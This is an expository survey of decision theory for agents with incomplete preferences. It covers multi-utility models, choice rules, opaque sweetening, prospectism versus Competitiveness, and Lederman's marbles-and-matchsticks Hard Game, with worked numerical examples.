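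Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni combined the two models in 2013. Their agent has a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions, and she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every pairing of a distribution with a utility function. Bewley's model is the special case with one utility function. If there is instead only one probability distribution, she can fail to rank two acts only because of her tastes, which the utility functions represent.

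Gaps can be wider when both w and π are unsettled. If π is exactly 0.5, the graduate prefers law with a pay score of 15 to music, as before. But if π may be as high as 0.75, music scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 when w is 0.3, and law scores 6.6, so the gap returns even though her tastes and the average pay haven't changed.

Karni and Vierø propose a way to measure the two sources separately. To measure how unsettled the graduate's beliefs are, we ask her to choose between a bet that pays $100 if the orchestra keeps its grant and lotteries that pay $100 with a known probability. If she prefers the bet when that probability is below 0.25, prefers the lottery when it is above 0.75, and has no preference in between, the measure is the width of that range, 0.5. Karni and Vierø prove that in the combined model this equals the spread of the probabilities in her set, whatever prizes we use. To measure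 how unsettled her attitudes to risk are, we ask her to choose between a lottery with known odds and guaranteed sums of money. The measure is the width of the range of sums where she has no preference.

### Choosing among the options that remain

The theory now ranks only some of the graduate's options, so it often leaves her with more than one to choose from. Sen's rule, called maximality, permits any option that no alternative beats. Levi's rule, called E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one function in the set.

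The rules disagree again if we add a teaching career that scores 5 for both pay and fulfilment. Sen's rule permits it, because law and music each score only 4.5 at one end of the range. Levi's rule forbids it, because at every point in the range, law or music scores at least 5.5.

Choices between two options cannot show which rule she follows, since the two rules always agree about pairs. In *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), the distinguishing feature of Sen's rule is that what an agent would accept from every pair determines what she would accept from any larger set. Levi's rule lacks this property, since it permits teaching when law is the only alternative and when music is the only alternative, but not when both are available.

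The rules also agree if the graduate can toss a coin between options. An even chance of law or music has an expected utility of 5.5 at every weight, so she prefers the coin toss to teaching, and even Sen's rule then forbids her to teach. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows that the rules coincide in general when an agent can randomise. He considers it an advantage of Levi's rule that it never permits an option that is worse than a random choice between others.

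Evren gives the example of Klaus, who is booking a restaurant for a guest who may prefer meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian dishes, and a third serves mediocre versions of both. Klaus cannot rank any two of them, but choosing at random between the first two may be better than booking the third. The economist Yuval Heller proposed in 2012 that rational agents should avoid options like the third restaurant, even if they do not randomise.

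One may doubt that the graduate could reasonably prefer tossing a coin between law and music to teaching, since she prefers neither career to teaching. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) turns this doubt into an argument against independence, and so against every theory that describes preferences by a set of utility functions.

Levi's rule can also give different answers for two sets of weights that describe the same preferences. Suppose teaching scored 6 and 6 instead. It would then be best at w = 0.5, but music would beat it at 0.3 and law at 0.7. Levi's rule permits teaching if we describe the graduate by the whole range of weights, but forbids it if we use only the two end weights. Anyone who applies the rule must therefore say which set to use. The natural choice is the one that includes all the compromises, as Levi proposed.

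A cautious agent might instead choose the option whose lowest score is highest. With the original scores, that is teaching, which never scores below 5, while law and music can each score as low as 4.5. Teaching is also the one career that Levi's rule forbids. When the gap comes from beliefs, the cautious rule at least makes sense, because a single utility function puts all the scores on the same scale. When it comes from tastes, the choice depends on arbitrary choices of scale. For example, with only the functions for w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, adding 10 to every score at w = 0.3 changes none of the graduate's preferences. But the lowest scores become 6.5 for law, 5 for teaching and 4.5 for music, so the cautious rule now selects law.

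All these rules apply to a single choice. It is a separate question whether an agent who follows one of them through a series of choices can end up worse off.

### Filling in the gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls preferences "coherently extendible" if, as Jeffrey requires, we could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. Each weight in the graduate's range gives one way to do this. If she settled on w = 0.6, she would prefer law to music by 6 to 5, keep the preferences she already has and satisfy all four axioms. Aumann's one-way function also fills the gaps, since it gives a complete ranking that respects every existing preference. But someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot satisfy the axioms by adding preferences, because the cycle would remain.

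The multi-utility theorem requires more than coherent extendibility. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee but has no preferences about gambles. His preferences could be completed coherently, so they meet Jeffrey's requirement. But independence requires him to prefer an even chance of tea or nothing to an even chance of coffee or nothing, which he doesn't. To have a multi-utility representation, he must already have every preference that is shared by all the acceptable ways of completing his ranking. Someone who thinks that rationality governs only the judgements a person has actually made will find Jeffrey's requirement more reasonable.

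Functions at the edge of the set may not be proper completions of the graduate's preferences. If law's pay score is exactly 14⅔, law ties with music at w = 0.3 and scores higher at every greater weight. According to Dubra and colleagues' theorem, she prefers law. But if she settled on w = 0.3, she would be indifferent and lose that preference.

Evren avoids this with a theorem in which the agent prefers one lottery to another only if every function gives it strictly more expected utility. On his account she has a gap at 14⅔, and every function in the set respects all her preferences. But she may fail to prefer an option that is better under some functions and worse under none. The two theorems rely on different forms of continuity. Dubra and colleagues assume that weak preferences still hold when we take limits, and Evren assumes that strict preferences still hold after small changes in the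 lotteries. A 1971 result by David Schmeidler implies that an agent with at least one strict preference can satisfy both conditions only if her preferences are complete.

### The set as a committee

We can also think of the set as a committee with one member for each utility function. The committee ranks law above music only if no member ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Evren compares Dubra and colleagues' agent to such a coalition, but he interprets his own theorem as describing several selves, any one of which might make the choice.

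A committee need not require unanimity. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied agents who weakly prefer an act if at least one of their plausible probability distributions favours it. These "justifiable" preferences are complete, unlike those of a committee that requires unanimity, but they are not transitive. Suppose π could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Law scores 5.5 and better-paid law 5.75, while music scores from 5 when π is 0.25 to 6 when π is 0.75. The graduate would weakly prefer law to music because law scores higher when π is 0.25. She would also weakly prefer music to better-paid law because music scores higher when π is 0.75. Transitivity would then require her to weakly prefer law to the same job with better pay, which she does not.

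Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study an agent with one or more selves, each with its own set of probability distributions. The agent weakly prefers one act to another if at least one self finds it at least as good under all of that self's distributions. Bewley's model is the special case with one self, and Lehrer and Teper's is the special case where each self has a single distribution.

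Nakamura and Yanagita consider two tests for ranking one act at least as high as another. An act passes the first if some self supports it under all of that self's probabilities, and the second if every self supports it under at least one of its own probabilities. Within this family, preferences are complete when we can describe them as requiring an act to pass at least one of the tests, and only then. Requiring an act to pass both tests corresponds to a weak form of transitivity, in which an agent who weakly prefers a sure outcome x to some act, and that act to a sure outcome y, also weakly prefers x to y. Agents who satisfy both completeness and this form of transitivity average the results of the two comparisons.

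A committee can also have just two members, one for the best case and one for the worst. In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2025), an agent prefers one act to another exactly when it does better in both cases. This generally ranks more pairs than Bewley's model. Suppose a theatre will get the grant if the orchestra loses it. As π rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the expected utility of the theatre job falls from 5.9 to 4.9, and that of the orchestra job rises from 5 to 6. The agent prefers the orchestra, which has the better best case and the better worst case. Bewley's agent doesn't rank the two jobs, because the theatre is better if π is 0.25 and the orchestra is better if π is 0.75.

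Other recent work replaces the imagined committee with a real group of people, each of whom may be unable to rank some options. If everyone weakly prefers A to B, the Pareto principle requires society to do so too. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed in 2015 that when each person has a set of utility functions, this principle requires every function in society's set to be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set. Society's set need not include every such sum. If every member of a family accepts all weights on pay from 0.3 to 0.7, the family could adopt 0.5 and rank all the options, although none of its members can.

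In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) add a second principle, Pareto\*, under which society should not weakly prefer A to B if nobody does. They prove that, for every combination of individual functions, society's set must then include some weighted sum of them. If both principles hold and everyone has the same set, society must have that set too. The family would therefore keep the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7.

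The same principle has much worse results when the gaps come from beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura's earlier paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), describes two politicians considering a reform. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the probability of Ann's good state is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the reform has an expected utility of 10 for Ann, and at 0.2 it has 10 for Bob, so neither weakly prefers the status quo, and Pareto\* forbids society to weakly prefer it. But the reform gives them an average of −20 in both states, so a society that weighs them equally should prefer the status quo.

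Ann and Bob agree only because each relies on a different probability, the one that favours their own interests. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if individuals' tastes are sufficiently diverse, Pareto\* requires society either to follow one person's tastes or to count only people who share a single precise probability distribution. The less demanding ordinary Pareto principle allows society to count everyone's tastes as long as they all find at least one distribution in common plausible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a further impossibility theorem for the ordinary principle, for a wider class of incomplete preferences than Bewley's.

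Kurata and Nakamura's solution is to apply Pareto\* only where people's tastes do not conflict. Suppose the reform would give both Ann and Bob 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, but Ann puts the probability of the first state between 0.6 and 0.8 and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is convinced that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. A society that adopted Ann's 0.8 as its only probability would approve the reform anyway. The restricted principle prevents this by requiring that, for every pair of probabilities held by Ann and Bob, society's set include some weighted average of the two.

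## Choosing between gambles when the outcomes cannot be ranked

An agent described by a set of utility functions can prefer one gamble to another even when she cannot rank the prizes, but philosophers disagree about whether she should. Most of the debate concerns a puzzle from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Hare considers someone with a preferential gap between two prizes, A and B, that remains when either one is slightly improved, and asks what she should do when a coin flip determines which prize she gets.

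### Two boxes and a dollar

Let A be a skiing holiday and B a beach holiday, the prizes in Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019). A host flips a fair coin where a traveller cannot see it. If it lands heads, the host puts a voucher for A in the right box and a voucher for B in the left. If it lands tails, the host does the reverse. The traveller then watches the host add a dollar to the right box, and she must choose one of the boxes.

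| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | skiing + $1 | beach + $1 |
| Left box | beach | skiing |

This is called opaque sweetening because she can see the sweetening but not the prizes. She may certainly take the right-hand box, but the question is whether she has to.

*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) sets out Hare's two arguments that she must take the right box. One is that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and she knows of no reason to take the left. Each box has an even chance of holding either voucher, so anything she could say for the left box is also true of the right.

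The other argument compares the puzzle with an easier choice. Suppose there is only one box, a coin flip has determined which voucher is in it, and she can take it with or without a dollar. Obviously she should take the dollar, because she then has an even chance of skiing plus a dollar or the beach plus a dollar, rather than an even chance of skiing or the beach. In the original puzzle, the right box offers the same prospect (the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities) as taking the dollar, and the left box offers the same prospect as leaving it. If prospects determine what she may choose, she must take the right box.

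But Hare also saw a strong case for letting her take either box. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between the beach and skiing plus a dollar. If it landed tails, she is choosing between skiing and the beach plus a dollar. She has no preference in either case. So she already knows that she doesn't prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left, and that she would be free to take the left box if she had all the facts. It seems strange that she should lose this freedom just because she doesn't know how the coin landed.

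### Prospectism and deferentialism

Hare sees two ways for decision theorists to approach the problem, and he developed a theory for each. He leaned towards the one he called prospectism, which permits an act if and only if the act has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling in the gaps in the agent's preferences. It therefore works like Levi's rule, with a utility function for each coherent way of filling in the gaps.

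Deferentialism, the competitor to prospectism, allows you to defer to the judgement of your better-informed self. A review of Hare's 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. Deferentialism allows you to still have no preference when you do not know which rescue would save which person. Under prospectism, you would have to choose the faster rescue if each rescue were equally likely to save either person.

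We can see why prospectism requires the traveller to take the dollar by considering two utility functions that rank the holidays differently and assign different values to a dollar.

| | Skiing | Beach | Extra dollar | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 6 | 0.01 | 8.01 | 8 |
| Second function | 4 | 9 | 0.02 | 6.52 | 6.5 |

On the first function, the right box has an expected utility of ½ × 10.01 + ½ × 6.01 = 8.01, and the left has ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8. The right box wins on both functions, and Doody shows that it wins on every other function too. For any utility function u,

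EU(right) − EU(left) = ½[u(skiing + $1) − u(skiing)] + ½[u(beach + $1) − u(beach)].

Both brackets are positive however the function ranks skiing against the beach, because she prefers each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without one. An agent with a multi-utility representation therefore prefers the right box, since every function in her set ranks it higher. Doody adds that nearly all the theories economists have proposed for incomplete preferences give the same result.

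### Must she be allowed an option that is never worse?

Bales and colleagues call an act competitive if, whatever happens, its result is not worse than that of any alternative. Their principle, Competitiveness, is that competitive acts are always permissible. The left box is competitive because its contents are not worse than the right box's, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Prospectism forbids taking the left box, so they reject prospectism.

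The principle applies only when the choice of act does not affect how likely each state of the world is. For example, sheltering during an air raid makes death less likely, so the principle does not justify staying out of an uncomfortable shelter, even for someone who would rather avoid the discomfort whether they live or die.

Bales and colleagues derive Competitiveness from a stronger principle, which requires an agent to choose a competitive act when some of her options are competitive and others are not. They support this principle with a choice between an act that gives A+ in both of two states and an act that gives A in one state and B in the other. They think it is obvious that the agent must take the first act, and that the stronger principle best explains why. For the traveller, this means choosing skiing plus a dollar for certain over a gamble between skiing and the beach. But she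 could reasonably choose the beach over skiing plus a dollar if she were offered the two directly, so it is not clear why she must turn down a chance of the beach.

They also reply to both of Hare's arguments for taking the dollar. One is that she has a reason to take only the right box, and they answer it with the case of a person who has lost everything in a fire. A charity offers them two boxes. A coin flip determines which box contains a voucher for a suit shop and which contains one for a casual clothes shop. The right box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, the charity has added a suit to both boxes.

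| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | suit voucher + suit + $1 | casual voucher + $1 |
| Left box | casual voucher + suit | suit voucher |

The person would much prefer a casual wardrobe with one suit to any outcome with a suit voucher, so they should take the left-hand box. But if we list the benefits separately, each box offers a half chance of a suit voucher, a half chance of a casual voucher and a half chance of a suit, and only the right-hand box adds a dollar. Counting the benefits this way would therefore lead the person to choose the wrong box.

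The example shows that we should evaluate whole outcomes, since a suit can be worth more alongside casual clothes than alongside more suits. Prospectism already requires this, so the example is not an objection to it. The left box has a 50% chance of the best outcome and the right box has none, so their prospects differ by far more than a dollar. In Hare's puzzle, the whole outcomes are the same in both boxes except for the dollar.

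Bales and colleagues answer the comparison with a single box by changing the odds. Suppose the single box contains the skiing voucher if a die landed on six, and the beach voucher otherwise. The traveller should still obviously take the box with the dollar. Now suppose that in the two-box version, the skiing voucher is in the right box if the die landed on six, and in the left box otherwise. Prospectism no longer requires her to take the dollar. On the first utility function above, the left box scores about 9.3 and the right 6.7, because the left box is much more likely to contain the skiing voucher.

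A slightly biased coin is enough. If the probability of heads is 49.8%, the left box scores 8.008 on the first function and the right box 8.002, so she may take either. Bales and colleagues see this sensitivity as a sign that prospectism does not match the intuition meant to support it. But a prospectist can reasonably explain it. Once the odds are unequal, the left box gives her a better chance of skiing, which is a new reason to take it.

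Miriam Schoenfield defended a similar principle in 2014. She argued that you may take an option if you know that none of the others is actually more valuable. The point of decision theory is to help people with limited information get what they value. If the traveller knows that the right box will not get her anything more valuable than the left, a concern for value cannot justify a theory that requires her to take the right box.

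Doody finds this the best argument against prospectism so far, but replies that evidential decision theory, a form of expected utility theory, already breaks Schoenfield's rule in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You can also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. You know that, whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes will get you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. Evidential decision theory still recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. Doody thinks evidential decision theory is wrong, but the fact that people defend it shows that Schoenfield's rule is part of one conception of rationality, not of every one.

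Another view is that being rational means being able to explain your choice. If someone asked the traveller why she took the right box, she could mention the dollar. If she took the left, she could say that she might get to ski, or that her prize would not be worse than the other one, but both are just as true of the right box. So knowing that the left box is no worse does not count in favour of taking it.

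Doody also explains why Competitiveness can look more obvious than it is. When preferences are complete, "never worse" means the same as "always at least as good", and few people would forbid an option that is always at least as good as the others. If two options are each always at least as good as the other, they are equally good in every state, and we may treat them as interchangeable. But two options whose results an agent cannot rank are not interchangeable, because adding a dollar to one of the results need not settle which she prefers.

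**Comparing outcomes across states.** In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Bader asks why we should compare acts state by state. The siren example shows that this comparison can mislead when acts affect the probabilities of states. When they do not, the comparison works, but this could be because the results we compare occur in the same state or because they are equally likely. Bader thinks it is because they are equally likely. If he is right, we may compare what the right box holds on heads with what the left box holds on tails, and what the right box holds on tails with what the left box holds on heads. The traveller gets a dollar more from the right box in both comparisons.

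Rabinowicz also argues for taking the dollar, and his analysis of value in terms of rationally required preferences suggests why. Someone who settled on preferring skiing to the beach, or the beach to skiing, would take the right box. If the only other permissible attitude is indifference, every permissible attitude to the holidays favours the right box.

### Paying for the better box, or rolling a die

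Doody defends prospectism against Competitiveness, but he thinks a different example counts against prospectism. In this example, the host lets the traveller either pay a small fee, say ten cents, for the right box or roll a die for free. If the die lands on one, she gets the left box. Otherwise, she gets the right box.

| | Heads, die on 1 | Heads, die on 2–6 | Tails, die on 1 | Tails, die on 2–6 |
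|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | skiing + $0.90 | skiing + $0.90 | beach + $0.90 | beach + $0.90 |
| Roll | beach | skiing + $1 | skiing | beach + $1 |

Both options give her an even chance of either holiday. Paying also gives her 90 cents for certain, while rolling gives her a five-sixths chance of a dollar, which is worth about 83 cents on average. If she values small sums linearly, prospectism requires her to pay.

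However, rolling never gives her a worse result than paying. If the die lands on one, she gets a different holiday than she would have by paying, but she prefers neither result. If it lands on anything else, she gets the same holiday with ten cents more. Doody says that rolling "predominates" over paying, since it is never worse and sometimes better. He thinks an agent must be allowed to choose an option that predominates over all the others.

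The traveller who takes the left box in Hare's puzzle has nothing to say in its favour. But if she rolls the die, she can say that she will probably get something she prefers to what paying would have got her, and certainly won't get anything worse. A prospectist could reply that the better prospect of paying outweighs these reasons. Doody answers that prospectism gives them no weight. Suppose we replace the dollar in the right box with whatever sum she values exactly as much as a five-sixths chance of a dollar, about 83 cents. Prospectism then permits her either to take the right box or to roll the die as before. It would also permit her to take the left box with a separate five-sixths chance of a dollar, which has the same prospect as rolling. But rolling, unlike that option, is likely to give her a result she prefers and certain not to give her a worse one. Prospectism treats the two options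 alike, and Doody doubts that something can be a reason if it never affects what we may do.

It is less clear that she has an extra reason to roll. If the die lands on one, she loses 90 cents and swaps one holiday for the other, with either direction equally likely. If it lands on any other number, she is ten cents better off for rolling. On average, rolling loses her 15 cents from the first possibility and gains her about 8 from the second. Doody's argument includes the gain but leaves out the loss, because the loss comes with a change of holiday and she cannot rank the results.

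A compromise would be to agree with prospectism about the two boxes but let her roll the die. Doody shows that this also leads to trouble, because her preferences would not be transitive. Suppose the right box contains two dollars, and she can add to the left box either one dollar or a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million. She prefers the dollar to the ticket, so she prefers the left box with the dollar to the left box with the ticket. On the compromise view, she should prefer the right box to the left box with the dollar, because she has no reason to favor the left. Transitivity would then require her to prefer the right box to the left box with the ticket. But on the compromise view she need not, because the left box with the ticket is never worse than the right box and might be much better.

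Doody ends up rejecting prospectism without recommending a replacement. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, he starts from opaque sweetening and derives an impossibility result, that no decision theory for people who cannot rank some outcomes can meet all of a handful of individually plausible requirements.

### A money pump against prospectism

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, shows that prospectism permits one. Suppose the traveller has a skiing voucher and a dollar. Prospectism allows her to swap both for a beach voucher, because some completions of her preferences rank the beach higher, and then to swap the beach voucher for a skiing voucher alone, because other completions rank skiing higher. She then pays a few cents to trade that for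 a skiing voucher and a dollar, which she prefers, and ends up with what she started with minus the few cents.

Prospectism doesn't force her to make the first two trades. Peterson objects that it permits a series of choices she knows in advance will end in a loss, and argues that we should reject any theory that does this. But these trades involve no uncertainty about which holiday she will get, and Competitiveness permits them too. Bales and colleagues acknowledge that agents with incomplete preferences face money pumps and set the problem aside. Because the pump is a problem for both views, it gives us no reason to prefer either.

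In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) tries to repair prospectism by treating the possible completions as voters. Without ties, three rankings of skiing with a dollar (A+), skiing (A) and the beach (B) keep A+ above A. Under the Borda rule, an option gets two points for each ranking in which it comes first, one for each in which it comes second and none for each in which it comes last.

| Ranking, best first | Skiing | Beach | Skiing + $1 |
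|---|---|---|---|
| skiing + $1, beach, skiing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| beach, skiing + $1, skiing | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| skiing + $1, skiing, beach | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The traveller should then follow the totals, so she refuses to give up skiing plus a dollar for the beach and avoids the money pump. Other voting rules would also work, as long as she sticks to one rule and it never breaks ties at random.

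However, the result depends on which options we include. In the table, the beach ranks above plain skiing, 3 to 1. Suppose we replace A+ with B+, which is the beach plus a dollar. Then B+ gets 5 points, skiing 3 and the beach 1, so skiing now ranks above the beach. If we include all four options, A+ and B+ tie. The vote therefore depends on which holiday has a sweetened version on the list, not on what the traveller thinks of the holidays.

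Kaivanto also argues that choosing A+ over B gives better than even odds of picking the option with the higher utility. He bases this on a guessing game in which one of two unknown numbers is revealed and the player can beat even odds by comparing it with a random threshold. Plain skiing is meant to serve as the threshold. But the argument assumes that when the beach ranks above plain skiing, it is as likely as not to rank below skiing plus a dollar. That is hard to believe if the two holidays could differ in value by far more than a dollar.

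### Why deferring to an informed self can fail

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives the most detailed case for taking the dollar. It defends Stochastic Dominance, the principle that you should prefer a gamble that gives better outcomes with the same probabilities. More exactly, you should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give you something you weakly prefer to that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so.

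Their example with money shows how natural the principle is. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more if the coin lands tails, but we should still prefer the first, because it offers equal chances of $4 and $2 while the second offers equal chances of $3 and $1. Which side of the coin brings each payment doesn't matter if the chances are the same.

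The opposing principle, Statewise Maximality, is that you need not prefer one gamble to another if you are certain not to prefer its outcome to the other's. This principle is about what the traveller may prefer and Competitiveness is about what she may choose, but both favour the left box. One defence of Statewise Maximality is that she may always adopt the attitudes she would have if she were fully informed. Francis and Gustafsson use an example with two tickets to show that this general rule is false.

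| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | skiing + $1 | skiing |
| Ticket 2 | skiing | skiing + $1 |

If she knew how the coin had landed, she would prefer the ticket that had won the dollar. Until she finds out, she should be indifferent, since both tickets offer the same even chance of a dollar. She should remain indifferent even though she knows that an informed person would not be. Rabinowicz made the same point in 2022.

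Two proposals would let her defer to her informed self about some attitudes and not others, but both fail. The first lets her defer about how two options are related, but not about how they are not related. The tickets are a counterexample, because "I prefer one or the other" describes how they are related, and she should not adopt that attitude either. The second lets her defer only about attitudes that determine what she should choose. But suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a bet wins $1 if she is right and loses $10 if she is wrong. Her informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet she should not bet.

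None of this proves that she is not permitted to defer when her informed self would lack a preference, but defenders of the argument now have to explain why that case is special.

### What it means to care about outcomes

Another defence of Statewise Maximality, close to Schoenfield's, is that gambles matter only because of the final outcomes they lead to. Francis and Gustafsson accept this claim but ask what it means. It can't mean that we should always choose the gamble more likely to give the outcome we prefer, because it can be reasonable to take a 40% chance of a large prize.

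We might instead compare two gambles by adding up how much better or worse one does in each state, weighted by probability, and counting a state as zero when we cannot rank its two outcomes. This method supports Statewise Maximality, but it also supports a stricter principle that requires us to prefer a gamble that is worse in no state and better in at least one. That principle can lead to a cycle of preferences, for example among three gambles over three equally likely states.

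| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | skiing + $1 | beach | skiing |
| G₂ | skiing | skiing + $1 | beach |
| G₃ | beach | skiing | skiing + $1 |

In state 1 the traveller prefers the outcome of G₁ to that of G₂, and in states 2 and 3 she has no preference, so the strict principle requires her to prefer G₁. It also requires her to prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same prospect. Bader tried to show something similar, but Francis and Gustafsson found that his published example does not quite produce a cycle.

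For a choice between two gambles, the strict principle is the same as the stronger principle of Bales and colleagues. Doody points out that Competitiveness could be true even if the stronger principle is false, so the cycle does not refute Competitiveness. But Bales and colleagues introduced Competitiveness as the simpler idea behind the stronger principle, and the cycle removes that support. Doody avoids the cycle by saying only that she may choose an option that predominates. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for permitting her to roll the die seem to be equally good reasons to prefer rolling it.

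On their own account, what matters is the considerations that make each outcome attractive. Suppose someone cannot rank careers as a lawyer and a poet, because law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. One gamble makes them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other makes them a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar of salary either way. Both gambles offer the same chance of a fulfilling career, but the second offers better prospects for pay. Taken together, these considerations favour the second gamble, even though the person would not prefer its outcome to the first gamble's on either heads or tails. Francis and Gustafsson use the same reasoning against Negative Dominance, the principle that you may prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

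This account works best when the considerations are independent. Sometimes they are not, as with the charity's boxes, and we then have to evaluate them together. Francis and Gustafsson's other argument does not require us to separate the considerations.

### An argument from the Sure-Thing Principle

The argument uses transitivity and Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, we may ignore those states when comparing them. The principle resembles the independence axiom.

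A person is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if they do not mind which outcome goes with which side of the coin. Must a person who cannot rank an apple and an orange be coin-flip indifferent between them? Francis and Gustafsson start with a third outcome that is worse than both in every respect, such as eating poison. They assume that people should be coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes when one is at least as good as the other in every respect that matters to them. So nobody should care whether heads means an apple and tails means poison, or the reverse, and the same goes for an orange and poison.

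Now take four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | apple | orange | poison |
| Q | poison | orange | apple |
| R | orange | poison | apple |
| T | orange | apple | poison |

1. P and Q both give an orange in state 2, so we can ignore that state. They differ only in whether the apple comes in state 1 and the poison in state 3, or the reverse. The agent is coin-flip indifferent between those outcomes, so she is indifferent between P and Q.
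2. Q and R both give an apple in state 3, and otherwise only swap the orange and the poison. She is indifferent between them.
3. R and T both give an orange in state 1, and otherwise only swap the apple and the poison. She is indifferent between them.
4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between P and T.
5. P and T both give poison in state 3. Ignoring that state, P gives an apple in state 1 and an orange in state 2, while T gives them the other way round. She is indifferent between these too, so she is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange.

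The same reasoning settles the original puzzle about the two holidays. Imagine a third box identical to the right box but without the dollar, so that it contains the skiing voucher on heads and the beach voucher on tails. The left box contains them the other way round. The traveller is coin-flip indifferent between the holidays, so she is indifferent between the left box and the third box. She prefers the right box to the third box because it gives her the same holiday plus a dollar however the coin lands. By transitivity, she prefers the right box to the left.

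The argument only assumes that the improvement from poison to an apple is worth the same on heads as on tails, and likewise for the improvement from poison to an orange. It never compares the two improvements. Francis and Gustafsson argue that they need not be comparable, in reply to the objection that measuring both fruits against poison puts them on a common scale and so lets the agent rank them.

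Someone who still accepts Statewise Maximality has to reject at least one of the assumptions:

- **Incomplete preferences are permissible.** If rationality requires completeness, the two principles never conflict. Francis and Gustafsson are not sure that preferential gaps are permissible, but a theory designed for agents with gaps cannot take this way out.
- **Coin-flip indifference holds between rankable outcomes.** Rejecting it means allowing someone to care whether it is heads or tails that brings the poison. The damage also spreads. If a person is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y but not between X and Z, then she cannot be coin-flip indifferent between Y and Z.
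- **The Sure-Thing Principle.** Some people already reject it because of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles violate it. But they would need a reason to reject it in this case, where the choices have nothing to do with a special liking for certainty.
- **Transitivity.** The first three comparisons involve only outcomes that the agent can rank. The apple and the orange meet in the same state only when we compare P with T. A defender of Statewise Maximality could therefore accept each indifference along the way and deny that they add up to indifference between P and T.

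Giving up transitivity looks like the best of these options for the defender, since it rejects the argument at the step where the preferential gap appears. Francis and Gustafsson admit that transitivity may be less compelling when preferences can have gaps, though they still find it more compelling than Statewise Maximality. But the defender would also lose the multi-utility theorem, which assumes transitivity and treats an option only as a list of outcomes and their probabilities. The left box and the third box have the same list, so the theorem treats them as the same option. To let the traveller treat them differently, the defender needs a way of evaluating gambles that tracks which outcomes occur together in each state. Bales and colleagues argue that a satisfactory theory must respect Competitiveness, but they do not provide such a theory.

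## A coin flip between two options you do not prefer

In Hare's puzzle, the traveller prefers some of the prizes that may be in the right box to some that may be in the left. For example, she prefers skiing with a dollar to skiing without one. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes a gamble that lacks this advantage. Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both, but she has no fixed rate for trading one for the other. Lederman calls the following coin flip the Hard Game:

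- On heads, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles.
- On tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks.

Mira prefers neither trade to keeping what she has. She is not indifferent either, because she still would not give up two marbles if she were offered a fifth matchstick. But on average she gains one matchstick and one marble by playing the game, and she would gladly accept those as a gift. Should she prefer to play?

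### Why every utility function favours the game

Suppose a matchstick is worth w to Mira and a marble 1 − w, and she can say only that w is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The trades are then worth:

- heads: 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2
- tails: 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads trade | −0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Tails trade | 2.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Hard Game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
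| Keeping what she has | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade is better than keeping what she has at some weights and worse at others, so she has a gap between each trade and keeping it. But the values of the two trades always add to 2, so the game is worth 1 at every weight. An agent with a multi-utility representation therefore prefers to play.

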